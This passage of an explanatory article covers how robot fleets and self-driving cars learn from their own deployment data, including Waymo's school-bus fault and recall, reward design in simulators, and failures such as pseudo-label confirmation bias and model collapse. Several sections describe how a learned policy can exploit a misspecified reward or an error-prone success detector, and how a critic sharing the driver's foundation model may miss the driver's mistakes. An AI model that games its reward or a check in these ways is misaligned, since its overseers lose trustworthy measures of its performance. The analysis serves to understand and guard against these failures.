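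The learner sent a new policy to the robots every 50 training steps. In a separate eight-hour run, a new version typically reached a robot in 38 seconds. The training procedure does not test a policy before sending it to the fleet, so a bad update could reach every robot within about a minute. The gated retraining described earlier would prevent this but slow learning.

After four hours, the shared policy had the highest average score:

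| Method | Data | Groceries | Long tasks | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | Demonstrations | 84% | 68% | 76% |
| HG-DAgger | Demonstrations and about 60 robot-hours with takeovers | 96% | 73% | 85% |
| RECAP | Demonstrations and about 120 robot-hours in two rounds | 95% | 77% | 85% |
| Learning While Deploying, before going online | The stored 652.5 hours | 97% | 79% | 88% |
| Learning While Deploying, after going online | The stored data and about 60 new robot-hours | 99% | 91% | 95% |

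The 95% average combines two kinds of score. Each grocery run counted as a success or a failure. For the long tasks, human graders scored each of five to eight stages and gave half marks for a stage with a small flaw or one retry. If a robot completed each stage with an independent probability of 0.91, it would finish a six-stage task in only 57% of runs. The stage scores therefore measure progress through a task better than they predict how often a robot would complete it.

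The comparison between methods is also less direct than it looks in the table. Wang and colleagues adapted RECAP from single tasks to eight at once, and neither RECAP nor HG-DAgger used the failed runs and deliberate exploration in the stored data. The clearest evidence for learning during deployment is the rise from 79% to 91% on the long tasks, because both scores come from the same method, before and after online learning.

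### Collective Experience Learning

Both of these systems can use corrective actions from people. Yu and colleagues stopped collecting human actions after an initial phase of demonstrations and takeovers. In their approach, Collective Experience Learning, robots learn from one another's successful runs, and failures determine which parts of those runs the robots practice most.

Suppose a robot packing a phone fails to fit it into its slot in the box, and an operator labels the run a failure. The system takes up to three seconds of camera images and joint positions from just before the end of the run, leaving out the last third of a second, which may show only the aftermath.

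It then searches the fleet's recent successful runs for the ten closest matches, each from a different run. The comparison allows for differences in speed, because a successful robot may have moved through the same positions faster or slower. The system extends each match by a second at both ends, since the extra second at the end may show how another robot got the phone into the slot.

Finally, the system makes the actions in these segments more likely to appear in training. The weight of each chunk of actions changes according to

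new weight = 0.88 × old weight + share of the chunk inside a selected segment

If two chunks start with a weight of 1 and a search selects only the first, their weights become 1.88 and 0.88. Training will then use the first about twice as often. If later searches don't select it, each one reduces its weight by 12%, so old failures gradually lose influence. The policy never imitates the failed actions.

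Yu and colleagues explain the benefit with a simplified model in which a task has several independent stages that must all succeed. A small training step on successful examples from a stage with failure rate φ raises the overall success rate in proportion to φ². Training on a stage that fails 20% of the time therefore raises overall success 100 times as much as the same training on a stage that fails 2% of the time.

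They tested each policy in 120 trials, divided between two robots that had not supplied any training data:

| Task | Robots in training | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Folding clothes | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% |
| Charging a phone | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% |
| Assembling a stool | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| Packing a phone | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% |

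In phone packing, the number of successful trials rose from 95 to 118 out of 120 (98.3%), far more than chance would explain. Fleet size seemed to matter, since training with 16 robots gave a success rate of only 86.7%. But each robot worked for the same length of time, so a larger fleet also supplied more data. The experiment can't show whether 16 robots working six times as long would have done as well.

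With eight robots, training made the policy worse than it was at the start in both phone packing and stool assembly. Yu and colleagues suggest that a small fleet may not collect enough varied successes to match its failures. The method has no good example to select if no robot has recovered from a particular situation. It may also miss an earlier cause of a failure, such as a charger that a robot placed badly a minute before the lid failed to close.

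The policy learns from its own actions, so this is a form of self-training, with the operators' labels as the outside check. In a further test with 16 robots, training on all successful actions equally reduced success in phone packing from 79.2% to 64.2%. Success also fell below its starting level when the selected segments lacked the extra seconds (57.5%), when old weights faded faster (70.8%) and when the robots received new policies five times as often (75.0%). A builder adopting the method would need to retest these settings for each new task.

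The results also beat RECAP's by an average of 11.5 percentage points, but the researchers gave RECAP just one round of training. AgiBot, which makes the robots, took part in both this study and Learning While Deploying, so neither comparison with Physical Intelligence's method is independent.

### Keeping a large fleet's data consistent

The 96-robot run lasted from 10:37 to 18:30, with an hour's break for lunch, and the robots attempted the task 9,834 times. Twenty-two robots had at least one fault. The software restarted each robot's program separately while the others carried on, and the fleet lost only 1.3% of its working time to faults.

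Restarts can corrupt the data without triggering an error message. The policy runs on remote servers, so a robot could crash after sending an observation and restart before the answer arrives. It might then carry out an action meant for an earlier situation, and the log would pair that action with the wrong observation. To prevent this, the system labels every message with the identity of the program that sent it and discards answers meant for a program that has stopped. Each answer also includes the version of the policy that produced it, which helps engineers undo a bad update.

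Robots also differ in speed. Yu and colleagues replayed the day's timings and found that the fleet would have collected only a third as many runs if every update had waited for one run from each robot.

### Forgetting old skills

Continued training can damage skills that the new data do not cover, because every skill depends on the same parameters. Suppose a parameter θ works best at 2 for folding shirts and at 4 for folding towels, and the loss for each task is the squared distance between θ and that task's best value. Training on towels alone moves θ from 2 to 4 and raises the loss for shirts from 0 to 4. Training on equal amounts of both moves θ to 3, where each task has a loss of 1. Training a large network can more easily find parameters that suit both tasks, but it needs data from both.

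The fleet's own records may not show that the robots are losing a skill. If the robots now fold only towels, their success rate can rise for months while they lose the ability to fold shirts. Engineers can detect this by testing every new version of the model on a fixed set of old tasks.

The three methods guard against forgetting in different ways:

- RECAP starts each round of training from the original general model instead of the latest version. Amin and colleagues found that this helped to prevent the policy from drifting over several rounds.
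- Learning While Deploying mixes old data into every batch. During deployment, it also freezes the part of the policy that interprets images and language.
- Collective Experience Learning keeps a moving window of recent successes and leaves out the original demonstrations. A rare situation can therefore disappear from the training data.

None of the experiments measured how many older skills the policies kept. RECAP and Collective Experience Learning trained a separate policy for each task and tested it only on that task. The shared policy of Wang and colleagues did well on all eight of its tasks, so it did not improve on some by getting worse at others. But the general model it came from had learned from a wider range of data, and the tests covered only those eight tasks.

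### The work people still did

People remained essential in all three studies, although their work differed:

| Method | Human work while the robots learned | Extent of learning |
|---|---|---|
| RECAP | Labelling outcomes, resetting the scene and, on some tasks, taking over | Up to two rounds |
| Learning While Deploying | Taking over when a robot needed correction | Four hours |
| Collective Experience Learning | Labelling outcomes, resetting the scene and watching for danger | Less than eight hours for the 96-robot run |

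In the 96-robot experiment, the fleet finished about 24 runs a minute, and operators had to label each run and prepare the scene for the next. This work takes less skill than steering a robot by remote control, but it grows with the fleet. A robot in a customer's home would have nobody to put the phone and charger back on the table. It would also need another source of labels, and wrong labels could teach it to repeat failures.

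Nobody let these systems update themselves without supervision for months, so it is unclear whether gains made over a few hours would last. Over months, products and furniture change, cameras shift and grippers wear out, and the policy learns increasingly from data that its own earlier versions produced.

The experiments did not measure harm to bystanders either. Most of the robots worked at a table or a shelf, and Wang and colleagues state that their method does not explicitly model safety. The rewards depended on whether the robot finished the task and, in RECAP, how quickly. If an arm narrowly missed a child's hand and then packed the phone correctly, the run would count as a success, and training could make the same movement more likely. Developers of self-driving cars face this problem on public roads, so they need records of near misses as well as completed trips.

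## How self-driving cars learn from their own driving

A robotaxi company can draw on far more data than any of the robot fleets above, but a bad update could injure people in several cities on the same day. Companies therefore use people, tests and simulators in the steps between recording a car's logs and releasing its next model. Waymo has described this process in some detail, and it had to give US regulators an account, with dates, of how it corrected a fault in its cars' behavior around school buses.

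### Frozen models on the road

Waymo's cars appear to run frozen models. According to the company, the cars record data as they drive, training happens elsewhere, and an improved version reaches the road only after passing a safety review.

Waymo's December 2025 recall filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, supports this reading (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). Waymo reports that its 20 August software release introduced the school-bus fault and its 5 November release fixed it, and estimates that all 3,067 recalled cars had the fault. If each car had been changing its own parameters, the fault would have been very unlikely to begin and end with specific releases and affect every car.

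The cars can still take in new information between releases, because Waymo continuously updates the maps that serve as their memory of the road.

Pony.ai, a Chinese robotaxi company, also retrains its model offline. These examples don't rule out commercial cars that learn as they drive, but regulation gives companies a reason to avoid it. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for the exact software version in use at each school-bus incident, and for the date and reason of every related change since March 2020. If each car learned separately, a company could have thousands of versions to document.

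### Eight weeks from a mistake to a fix

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had folded its stop arm, the sign that swings out while children get on or off. Nobody fined Waymo for this, but the company's monitoring identified the event, and it turned out to be the first known case of the fault. Waymo's filing gives the dates that followed:

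| Date in 2025 | Step | Days after the first known case |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September | A car drives on past a stopped school bus | 0 |
| October | Engineers analyse a rise in such events and find the fault | 9 to 38 |
| 30 October | A safety committee approves a fix outside the normal release schedule | 38 |
| 5 November | The first cars receive the fix | 44 |
| 17 November | All affected cars have it | 56 |
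| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall | 71 |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall | 79 |

The recall did not bring any cars into a garage. It put on record an update that every affected car already had.

The fault came from a feature meant to keep Waymo's cars from holding up priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. The feature had caused no such trouble until the August release changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car would then drive on to clear the path. Testing the predictions alone might not have revealed the fault, because it arose from how another part of the software used them.

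The fix stops the car from prioritizing clearing the way when it should stay still for a bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. In its filing, Waymo calls the fix a software update, which could mean a retrained network, a new rule or both, and does not attribute the August change to training on the fleet's own driving. The case is therefore better evidence of how Waymo detects faults and releases fixes than of what its models learn from their own results.

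It is also hard to tell how much Waymo's own monitoring contributed to how quickly it responded. Its engineers were still working on the problem when NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after a media report of a Waymo car driving round a stopped school bus.

### Waymo's inner and outer loops

Waymo divides its usual learning process into two loops. In the inner loop, the driving model trains by reinforcement learning in a simulator.

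The outer loop starts with real trips and has five steps:

1. An AI model called the critic searches the logs of driverless trips for poor driving.
2. Waymo generates a better way to handle each event that the critic has flagged.
3. The improved behaviour becomes training data for the driving model.
4. Waymo tests the new model in the simulator, where the critic checks that the problem has gone.
5. The company releases the model if its safety framework finds no unreasonable risk.

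In the 22 September event, the better behaviour would have been to stay still until the bus folded its stop arm. The second step can therefore supply an action missing from the log, like the hard stops in the earlier braking example. But the result of that action comes from a simulator, so the method works only as well as the simulator predicts what would have happened.

The critic makes this possible at scale. Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week, and a person would need 40,000 hours to watch just one million miles at an average of 25 mph. The critic's criteria include safety, traffic law, comfort and how smoothly the car makes progress. These can conflict, as they did when the car had to choose between waiting for the bus and getting out of its way, so a critic must also weigh them correctly.

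### A driver and a critic with the same blind spot

Waymo warns that without a discerning critic, the driver risks "grading its own homework". Yet it builds the driver, the simulator and the critic by adapting one model, the Waymo Foundation Model, to each task. Waymo presents this as a strength because an improvement to the shared model can help all three, though a gap in that model can also affect all three.

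Suppose the driver makes a serious mistake in one of every 1,000 encounters with a school bus, and the critic misses 5% of these mistakes. If the two models' errors are independent, one encounter in 20,000 contains a mistake the critic misses. Now suppose half of the driver's mistakes involve something the shared model can't recognise, such as an unusual pattern of warning lights, and the critic misses all of those and 5% of the rest. It then misses 52.5% of the mistakes, so about one encounter in 1,900 contains a missed mistake. The simulator might not expose the problem either if it never generates a bus with that pattern.

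The critic is still useful even though it shares a foundation model with the driver. Like the onboard validation layer, it can use the shared model's explicit descriptions of objects and roads. When it works on logs, it also has more time than the driver and can use later frames, for example to check whether the stop arm was still out as the car went by. Waymo's engineers examine the most complex cases themselves.

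An assessor could measure how much the blind spots overlap by collecting mistakes that people outside the company found and counting how many the critic had already flagged. NHTSA has asked Waymo how it first learned of each school-bus incident and, if Waymo found the incident itself, which internal process found it. The answers would provide some of the data.

### Why a replayed drive can mislead

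Waymo also considers open-loop replays insufficient for testing a driving model. A replay can raise false alarms. Suppose the recorded car slowed to let a van merge, but the new model keeps its speed. In the replay the van merges anyway, and the test reports a crash that a real van driver might have avoided. A replay can also hide a danger. If the new model moves closer to a cyclist, the recorded cyclist rides straight on, whereas a real one might swerve into the next lane.

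The recorded images also show the street only from where the car went. Engineers can reconstruct the scene in three dimensions, but according to Waymo, purely reconstructed scenes break down visually when the simulated route differs too much from the recorded one. Waymo instead generates the camera and lidar data with a model built on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's system for creating interactive 3D worlds. Its engineers can then test whether a car that gave way could have safely gone ahead.

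Generated data can look realistic and still be wrong. If a parked lorry blocked the original car's view, the recording doesn't show what was behind it, so the simulator has to generate that part of the scene. A safe result then shows only that the new model can handle the simulated scene, which may differ from the real one.

### Training on the consequences

Most vision-language-action models for driving learn by imitating recorded drivers in an open loop, so their small errors can compound on the road. NVIDIA's AlpaGym framework lets developers train models in a closed loop instead.

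AlpaGym starts with a model trained this way, such as NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, which has 10 billion parameters. The model drives through simulated scenes, and the software scores every run. The default training algorithm, GRPO, then compares the runs. For example, if four attempts at a scene score 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and −9.2, their average is −1.65, so training encourages the first three and discourages the fourth.

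NVIDIA suggests starting with a simple reward:

reward = progress − 10 × collision − 5 × leaving the road − 0.01 × distance from the recorded path

Suppose progress runs from 0 to 1, a collision counts as 1 and the software measures distance in metres. A more aggressive manoeuvre that raises progress by 0.2 increases the overall score as long as it raises the chance of a collision by less than 2 percentage points. No passenger would accept that trade, but training could teach the software to make it if the developers kept these weights.

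The formula also has no term for traffic law. If the recorded driver waited for a school bus and the model drives past it without touching anyone, the model loses points only for leaving the recorded path. At an average distance of 15 metres from that path, the penalty is 0.15 points, less than the 0.2 points the model might gain for progress. NVIDIA advises developers to add terms for the failures they see in simulation, which would fix this failure only after someone noticed it.

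A rising score shows that the model is doing better by this formula in this simulator. NVIDIA uses the scores to check that training works and to select versions for further testing. Developers then have to run those versions on scenarios they kept out of training, and success there still depends on how well the simulated traffic matches real traffic.

### Choosing which drives to learn from

Most driving is uneventful, so a company with a large fleet needs a way to find the recordings worth learning from. One method is shadow mode, in which a new model runs in the car and receives the sensor data but does not control the car. The software compares the new model's output with what the car or its driver did, and can save the recording when they differ.

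At Tesla's Autonomy Day in April 2019, Andrej Karpathy, then the company's director of AI, described how Tesla taught a network to predict when a car in the next lane would cut in. Customers' cars sent back recordings of cut-ins, and each recording provided its own label because it showed what the other car did next. Tesla then ran the trained network in shadow mode in customers' cars and used its wrong predictions as further training examples.

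Shadow mode works well for testing predictions, such as whether another car will cut in, because the recording shows what the car did. It is less informative about driving decisions. If the shadow model would have braked and the driver did not, the recording can't show how the traffic behind would have responded. The model under test is still running in an open loop, even in live traffic, because its decisions don't control the car.

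Pony.ai gives its AI a larger role in deciding what data to collect. Verdict reports that the company's training platform, PonyWorld 2.0, keeps a structured record of the reasons for the car's decisions and looks for situations where the outcome did not match the intended one. It then assigns human teams to collect real examples of those situations for retraining. Pony.ai plans to have more than 3,000 vehicles by the end of 2026, so directing people to the most useful examples could save a lot of work.

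This kind of self-diagnosis can detect a car that planned to stop for a school bus and failed, but it is less likely to detect one that wrongly planned to go, since the car's action matched its plan. To catch that mistake, the company needs a standard that doesn't come from the car.

### School buses with cameras in Austin

Such a standard exists in Austin, Texas, where the school district, Austin ISD, has cameras on all 519 of its buses to record drivers who pass illegally, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Software selects possible violations, staff at the camera company filter them, and the district's police decide which ones deserve a ticket, all without relying on Waymo's models.

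FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports that the district released video of 19 violations that Waymo cars committed between 19 August and 14 November 2025. Waymo's recall filing links only 12 citations to the fault, the earliest from 25 September. It describes cars that slowed or stopped and then drove on, but the district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, said that some did not stop at all. The recalled fault may therefore have been only one of the reasons the cars passed buses.

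On 5 November, Waymo told Austin ISD that it had updated the software to solve the problem. In a letter, the district reported five violations after that date, including one with a student still in the road (Austin ISD, 2025). The district demanded that Waymo stop operating while children travel to and from school, and Waymo refused.

Those five violations are weak evidence that the fix failed. All of them happened by 14 November, and Waymo did not finish installing the update until 17 November, so some or all of the cars involved may still have had the old software. The violations do suggest that Waymo gave its assurance too early.

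The later violations are harder to explain this way. The total had reached 24 by mid-January. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* dates the latest four to 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January. Every affected car had the update by then.

Waymo nevertheless reported a "material improvement", and the Austin figures are consistent with one. The rate fell from about 1.5 violations a week before mid-November to about 0.6 over the next two months. But the second period included school holidays. If they lasted three weeks, the old rate would have produced eight or nine violations in the remaining time, and five or fewer would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The number of Waymo cars on Austin's roads may also have changed.

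### A day of data collection

In early December, Hafezizadeh offered to let Waymo use the district's buses and a parking lot. Waymo brought two cars, the district provided seven buses from different manufacturers, and they worked together for four hours. Waymo said the aim was to collect data on various light patterns and conditions. Hafezizadeh said the cars committed another two or three violations afterwards.

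These violations are weak evidence about the value of the data, because a model trained on the new recordings was unlikely to be on the road before Christmas. Waymo's earlier, urgent fix had taken six weeks to get from the first known case to the first car. Waymo could use the recordings to learn how different buses' lights look to the sensors, but the parking lot where they were made lacked the traffic, side streets and children of a real bus stop.

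### The wrong answer on 12 January

The violation of 12 January had a different immediate cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes it in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The NTSB investigates accidents and recommends safety measures but can't enforce them.

Just before 8 a.m., a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car then sent a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers. Nobody was hurt.

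The human check replaced the car's correct decision with a wrong one. A better driving model might have had high enough confidence to skip the check. Waymo could also improve the question sent to the worker, the video the worker sees or the worker's training, or program the car to wait whenever its own sensors still detect an extended stop arm. Only some of these changes involve learning from driving data.

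The event could also damage the training data. Its log pairs images of active signals with a remote worker's answer that they were inactive. If Waymo used that answer as a label without checking it, the next model could learn to make the same mistake. The bus's camera exposed this error, but most questions to remote workers arise where no outside camera is recording.

The NTSB established that the worker gave a wrong answer, but its preliminary report left the probable cause open, so the headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates the finding. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported that the investigation would likely take 12 to 14 months from January 2026, so a final report may not appear until early 2027.

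### Thousands of human violations

Human drivers commit nearly all of the violations in Austin. Waymo's cars accounted for 24 of the more than 7,000 that the district had issued by January, or about 0.3%. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told CBS News that its cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week across the United States and that none of the events in question involved a collision. He said the company is confident that its cars do better than human drivers.

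The Austin totals are not enough to confirm or refute this. Waymo's violation rate was about a third of the average if its cars made up 1% of the vehicles that met a stopped bus, but more than three times the average if they made up 0.1%. Peña's figure also covers the whole country, while the 24 violations come from one city. NHTSA has asked Waymo how many times each car has encountered a stopped school bus, which is the number needed for this comparison.

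Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, said that about 98% of the drivers who received a ticket in the first half of the school year did not receive a second. "The Waymos were not learning," he told The Texas Tribune, which reported that Waymo had received 25 tickets by early March. Comparing the fleet with individual drivers is unfair in one way, because a fleet meets many more buses than any one person does. But all the cars share the same software, so every car can repeat the same mistake until Waymo corrects them all with a single update.

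### NHTSA's second investigation

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, called a recall query, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency will examine whether the 2025 fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo completed the update.

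That finding is more serious than the Austin tickets alone would suggest. Of those 25 violations, 19 came before the update was complete, so NHTSA must have counted many incidents that are not in the district's total. But Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA is keeping its total confidential, so outsiders can't calculate a rate.

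Most of the incidents can happen after the fix even if the cars did not get worse. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the three months before the fix and 30 in the ten months after it. Then 60% happened after the fix, although the monthly rate fell from 6.7 to 3. A growing fleet would also raise the later number.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. That is longer than any gap between citations in the previous autumn, but it includes the summer holidays, and a citation usually requires a camera or a police officer to record the violation. The cars' logs could provide a fuller count if the software used to search them recognises stopped school buses more reliably than the driving software did.

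## Checking the outcome signal before training on it

Every learning loop needs an outcome signal that shows which actions went well. The signal can be wrong, as the Waymo remote worker's answer about a school bus was, but a camera on the bus exposed that error. An error is harder to find when the model produces the signal itself, because the same blind spot can affect both the action and its score.

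### Five signals ranked by independence

The table ranks five common signals by how much their errors depend on the model being trained, from least to most. The examples come from a robot that puts cups on a tray, except the one for agreement, which comes from a model that answers questions.

| Outcome signal | Example | How it fails | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical measurement | A scale under the tray registers the cup's weight | The sensor breaks, or the arm leans on the tray and produces the same reading | A second sensor disagrees, or readings shift suddenly |
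| Human label | An operator marks the attempt as a success | The operator is tired, can't see the cup or saw the model's answer first | Two people who label the same attempts separately disagree |
| Separate learned judge | Another network scores a video of the attempt | The judge prefers a certain look, or learned from the same data as the policy | Its scores rise, but human labels on a random sample do not improve |
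| Agreement among the model's own answers | The model answers 32 times, and the most common answer counts as correct | Most of the answers share one mistake | Agreement rises while accuracy on labelled examples falls |
| The model's own confidence | The model gives its answer a probability of 98% | Confident mistakes score as well as correct answers | Answers become very short or repetitive as confidence rises |

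A signal can be independent of the model without being accurate. A broken scale can be wrong every time, while the model's own majority answer may usually be right. But engineers can find the scale's fault without knowing anything about the model. A check that shares the model's errors will keep confirming them. Waymo's critic belongs in the third row, though it is less independent than most separate judges because it shares a foundation model with the driver.

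He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, similarly distinguish intrinsic rewards, which come from the model's own answers or confidence, from external ones, such as the result of running a program to see whether it works. They argue that a program test stays equally reliable as the model improves, while an intrinsic reward changes whenever the model does.

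Robots have fewer options for checking outcomes than language models do. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (Jiang, 2026) finds no counterpart to majority voting in robot manipulation. Software can check whether two maths answers are the same, but it has no such test for two arm movements, and each physical attempt takes time to run and reset. Robot builders therefore depend mostly on the first three rows. The last two still matter for the vision and language models inside the robot, which can train on their own output.

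### A detector that accepts one failure in ten

Suppose a camera-based success detector accepts 95% of true successes and 10% of failures. The share of wrong examples among those it accepts depends on how often the policy succeeds. If p is the policy's success rate,

wrong share = 0.10(1 − p) / [0.10(1 − p) + 0.95p]

| True success rate | Successes accepted per 10,000 attempts | Failures accepted | Wrong share of accepted examples |
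|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 475 | 950 | 67% |
| 30% | 2,850 | 700 | 20% |
| 80% | 7,600 | 200 | 2.6% |
| 95% | 9,025 | 50 | 0.6% |

The same detector that is good enough for refining a reliable skill can be useless for learning a new one. When only 5% of attempts succeed, two out of three attempts that the detector labels as successes in the training set are actually failures.

The detector also distorts the measured success rate. It accepts 35.5% of attempts when the policy succeeds in 30%, and 78% when the policy succeeds in 80%. An engineer who knows both error rates can correct for this by subtracting 10 percentage points from the measured rate and dividing the result by 0.85. The correction works only while the error rates stay the same, and training can change them.

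### How training raises the detector's error rate

Suppose that in all 700 accepted failures in the 30% row, the cup tipped over behind the gripper, where the camera couldn't see it. Engineers train the next policy to imitate the 3,550 accepted attempts, and it reproduces their mix of successes and failures exactly. The new policy succeeds 80% of the time and tips the cup over behind the gripper the other 20%.

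The detector's parameters haven't changed, but it now accepts every failure instead of one in ten, and the measured success rate is 100%. Another round of training changes nothing, because the accepted attempts contain the same 20% of hidden failures.

If the detector instead made its mistakes at random, it would reject nine out of ten of the remaining failures in the next round too. Repeating the same idealised training would raise the true success rate from 30% to 80%, then 97%, then more than 99%.

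The detector can also get worse if engineers retrain it on its own past decisions, because the 700 hidden failures then enter its training set as examples of success. Suppose the policy succeeds 30% of the time. If retraining raised the share of failures the detector accepts from 10% to 15%, the share of accepted examples that are actually failures would rise from 20% to 27%. This is self-training, even if the detector and the policy are separate networks.

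To catch either problem, engineers can have people check a random sample of attempts from another camera angle. In the example, checking 100 accepted attempts by the new policy would reveal about 20 failures. A detector with its original error rates would have let through only two or three at that level of success, so its errors must have changed. The sample should also include rejected attempts, since the detector may be rejecting a correct but unusual way of placing the cup. The checked examples need to stay out of the detector's training data to remain an independent test.

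### Why shared errors do more damage than random ones

Measurements on language models show the same difference between random and shared errors. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, calculated the direction in which training on correct labels would change a model's parameters, then corrupted some labels and calculated it again. They compared the two directions by their cosine, which is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and negative if they partly oppose each other.

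The labels marked answers to maths problems as right or wrong. Wilson and colleagues either flipped labels at random or flipped about the same share by a rule, choosing the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones:

| Share of labels flipped | Cosine, random flips | Cosine, flips by length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Sampling error can push the estimates slightly above 1. Training would still improve the model if 30% of the labels were flipped at random, but it would make the model slightly worse if the length rule flipped the same share.

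Random errors pull the parameters in different directions and largely cancel. Quadrupling the batch size only doubles their combined pull, while the pull of the correct signal quadruples once the batch is large enough. Errors that follow a rule all pull the same way, so their effect grows as fast as the signal and a larger batch doesn't help.

Random errors slow learning. If a share ε of the labels is flipped at random, the expected update shrinks to 1 − 2ε times its normal size, or 40% at ε = 0.3. By the same reasoning, a detector that randomly accepts 95% of successes and 10% of failures would shrink the expected update to 85%. But a camera's mistakes are seldom random, because they come from the same angle, lighting and kinds of object. An engineer should therefore count the wrong labels and also look for what they have in common.

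### Confirmation bias in pseudo-labels

Engineers often have far more images than people can label. With pseudo-labelling, they train a model on the labelled images, let it label the rest and then train it on its own labels.

Suppose a delivery robot's vision model gives a shadow on the pavement a 60% chance of being a kerb. If "kerb" becomes the training label, the next version might give it 70%, and the one after that 80%, without any new evidence. The model overfits to wrong pseudo-labels, becoming more confident in its mistakes and harder to correct. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) call this confirmation bias in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*.

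On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, simple pseudo-labelling with 4,000 true labels had an error rate of 11.4%. Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels to make the model less overconfident, reduced the error to 7.2%.

With only 500 true labels, mixup was not enough, and the error rate was 32.1%. Each training batch of 100 images contained about one true label, so the model was trained almost entirely on its own predictions. Arazo and colleagues found that setting a minimum number of true labels for each batch reduced the bias. A company with a small set of carefully checked recordings can do the same by making them a larger share of each training batch than they are of the fleet's data.

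Confirmation bias is hard to see in the training metrics. A model that has fitted its own wrong labels will have high accuracy on them, so the error will show only when the model is tested on examples that people labelled independently.

### Model collapse

A generative model's output can become less varied if each version of the model learns from the previous version's output. Researchers call this model collapse, and it can occur even when the model is a single bell curve.

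Start with a Gaussian, or normal distribution, and draw 100 samples. Fit a new Gaussian to them by maximum likelihood, draw 100 samples from that one, and repeat. The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. Because that mean lies closer to the samples than the true mean does, the fitted variance is on average only 99/100 of the variance that produced them. The expected variance therefore falls by 1% a generation, and after 100 generations it is

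0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

of the original. A few chains that keep a large variance pull this average up, and in the median chain only about 13% remains. The centre also wanders, typically by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation, because each generation inherits the sampling error of the one before.

Dividing by 99 instead of 100 removes the bias, so the expected variance stays level. But the variance of the median chain still falls to about 36% of its starting value after 100 generations, because random losses and gains multiply instead of adding. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) finds that biased estimation speeds up collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) reports an analysis showing that the variance of a refitted Gaussian goes to zero in the long run.

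Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) brought the problem to wide attention with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in *Nature*. They asked what would happen once language models had written much of the text on the internet, and found that indiscriminate training on such text causes irreversible defects in later models.

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), a reply published the same year, pointed out that earlier studies mostly replaced old data with new in each generation, while data sets in practice usually grow. In its experiments, replacing the real data led towards collapse, but keeping the real data and adding each generation's synthetic data to it avoided collapse. The Gaussian behaves similarly. If every generation trains on 100 fresh real samples as well as 100 from the previous model, the expected variance settles at about 99% of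 the original.

By 2025, the debate had shifted to how much real data is enough to prevent collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* cites one analysis in which collapse persists even when real and synthetic data are mixed, and others in which training is stable if the share of real data stays high enough. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) reports that accumulating all the data prevents collapse, but that the excess of synthetic data can leave the final model worse than one trained on real data alone. Keeping the original data is therefore a sensible minimum, but their weight in training also matters.

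A robot's own recordings differ from synthetic text because the world determines what happens after each action. The policy still chooses the actions, though, so their variety can shrink. A robot arm that learns only from its own successful reaches may gradually stop approaching cups from the left, and then fail when a box blocks the right side. Engineers can check for this by comparing the spread of angles, speeds and routes in each new batch of data with that of the original demonstrations.

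### Rewards from a model's own answers

Reinforcement learning can repeat the same feedback within a single training run. In the simplest form, a language model answers a question many times and every answer that matches the majority earns a reward of 1, so no one has to supply the correct answer.

He and colleagues show why this makes the model's most likely answer even more likely. In their analysis, a full update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by a fixed factor. If the factor is 2, an answer that starts with a probability of 60% rises to 75%, 86% and then 92% over three updates, whether it is right or wrong. Real updates are smaller but move the probability in the same direction.

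The method can work well at first, because a model's most common answer is often correct. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model this way, using 32 answers per question. Its peak accuracy on unseen competition problems was about double the original model's. With two of the three training sets, it roughly matched the peak accuracy of a model trained on true answers.

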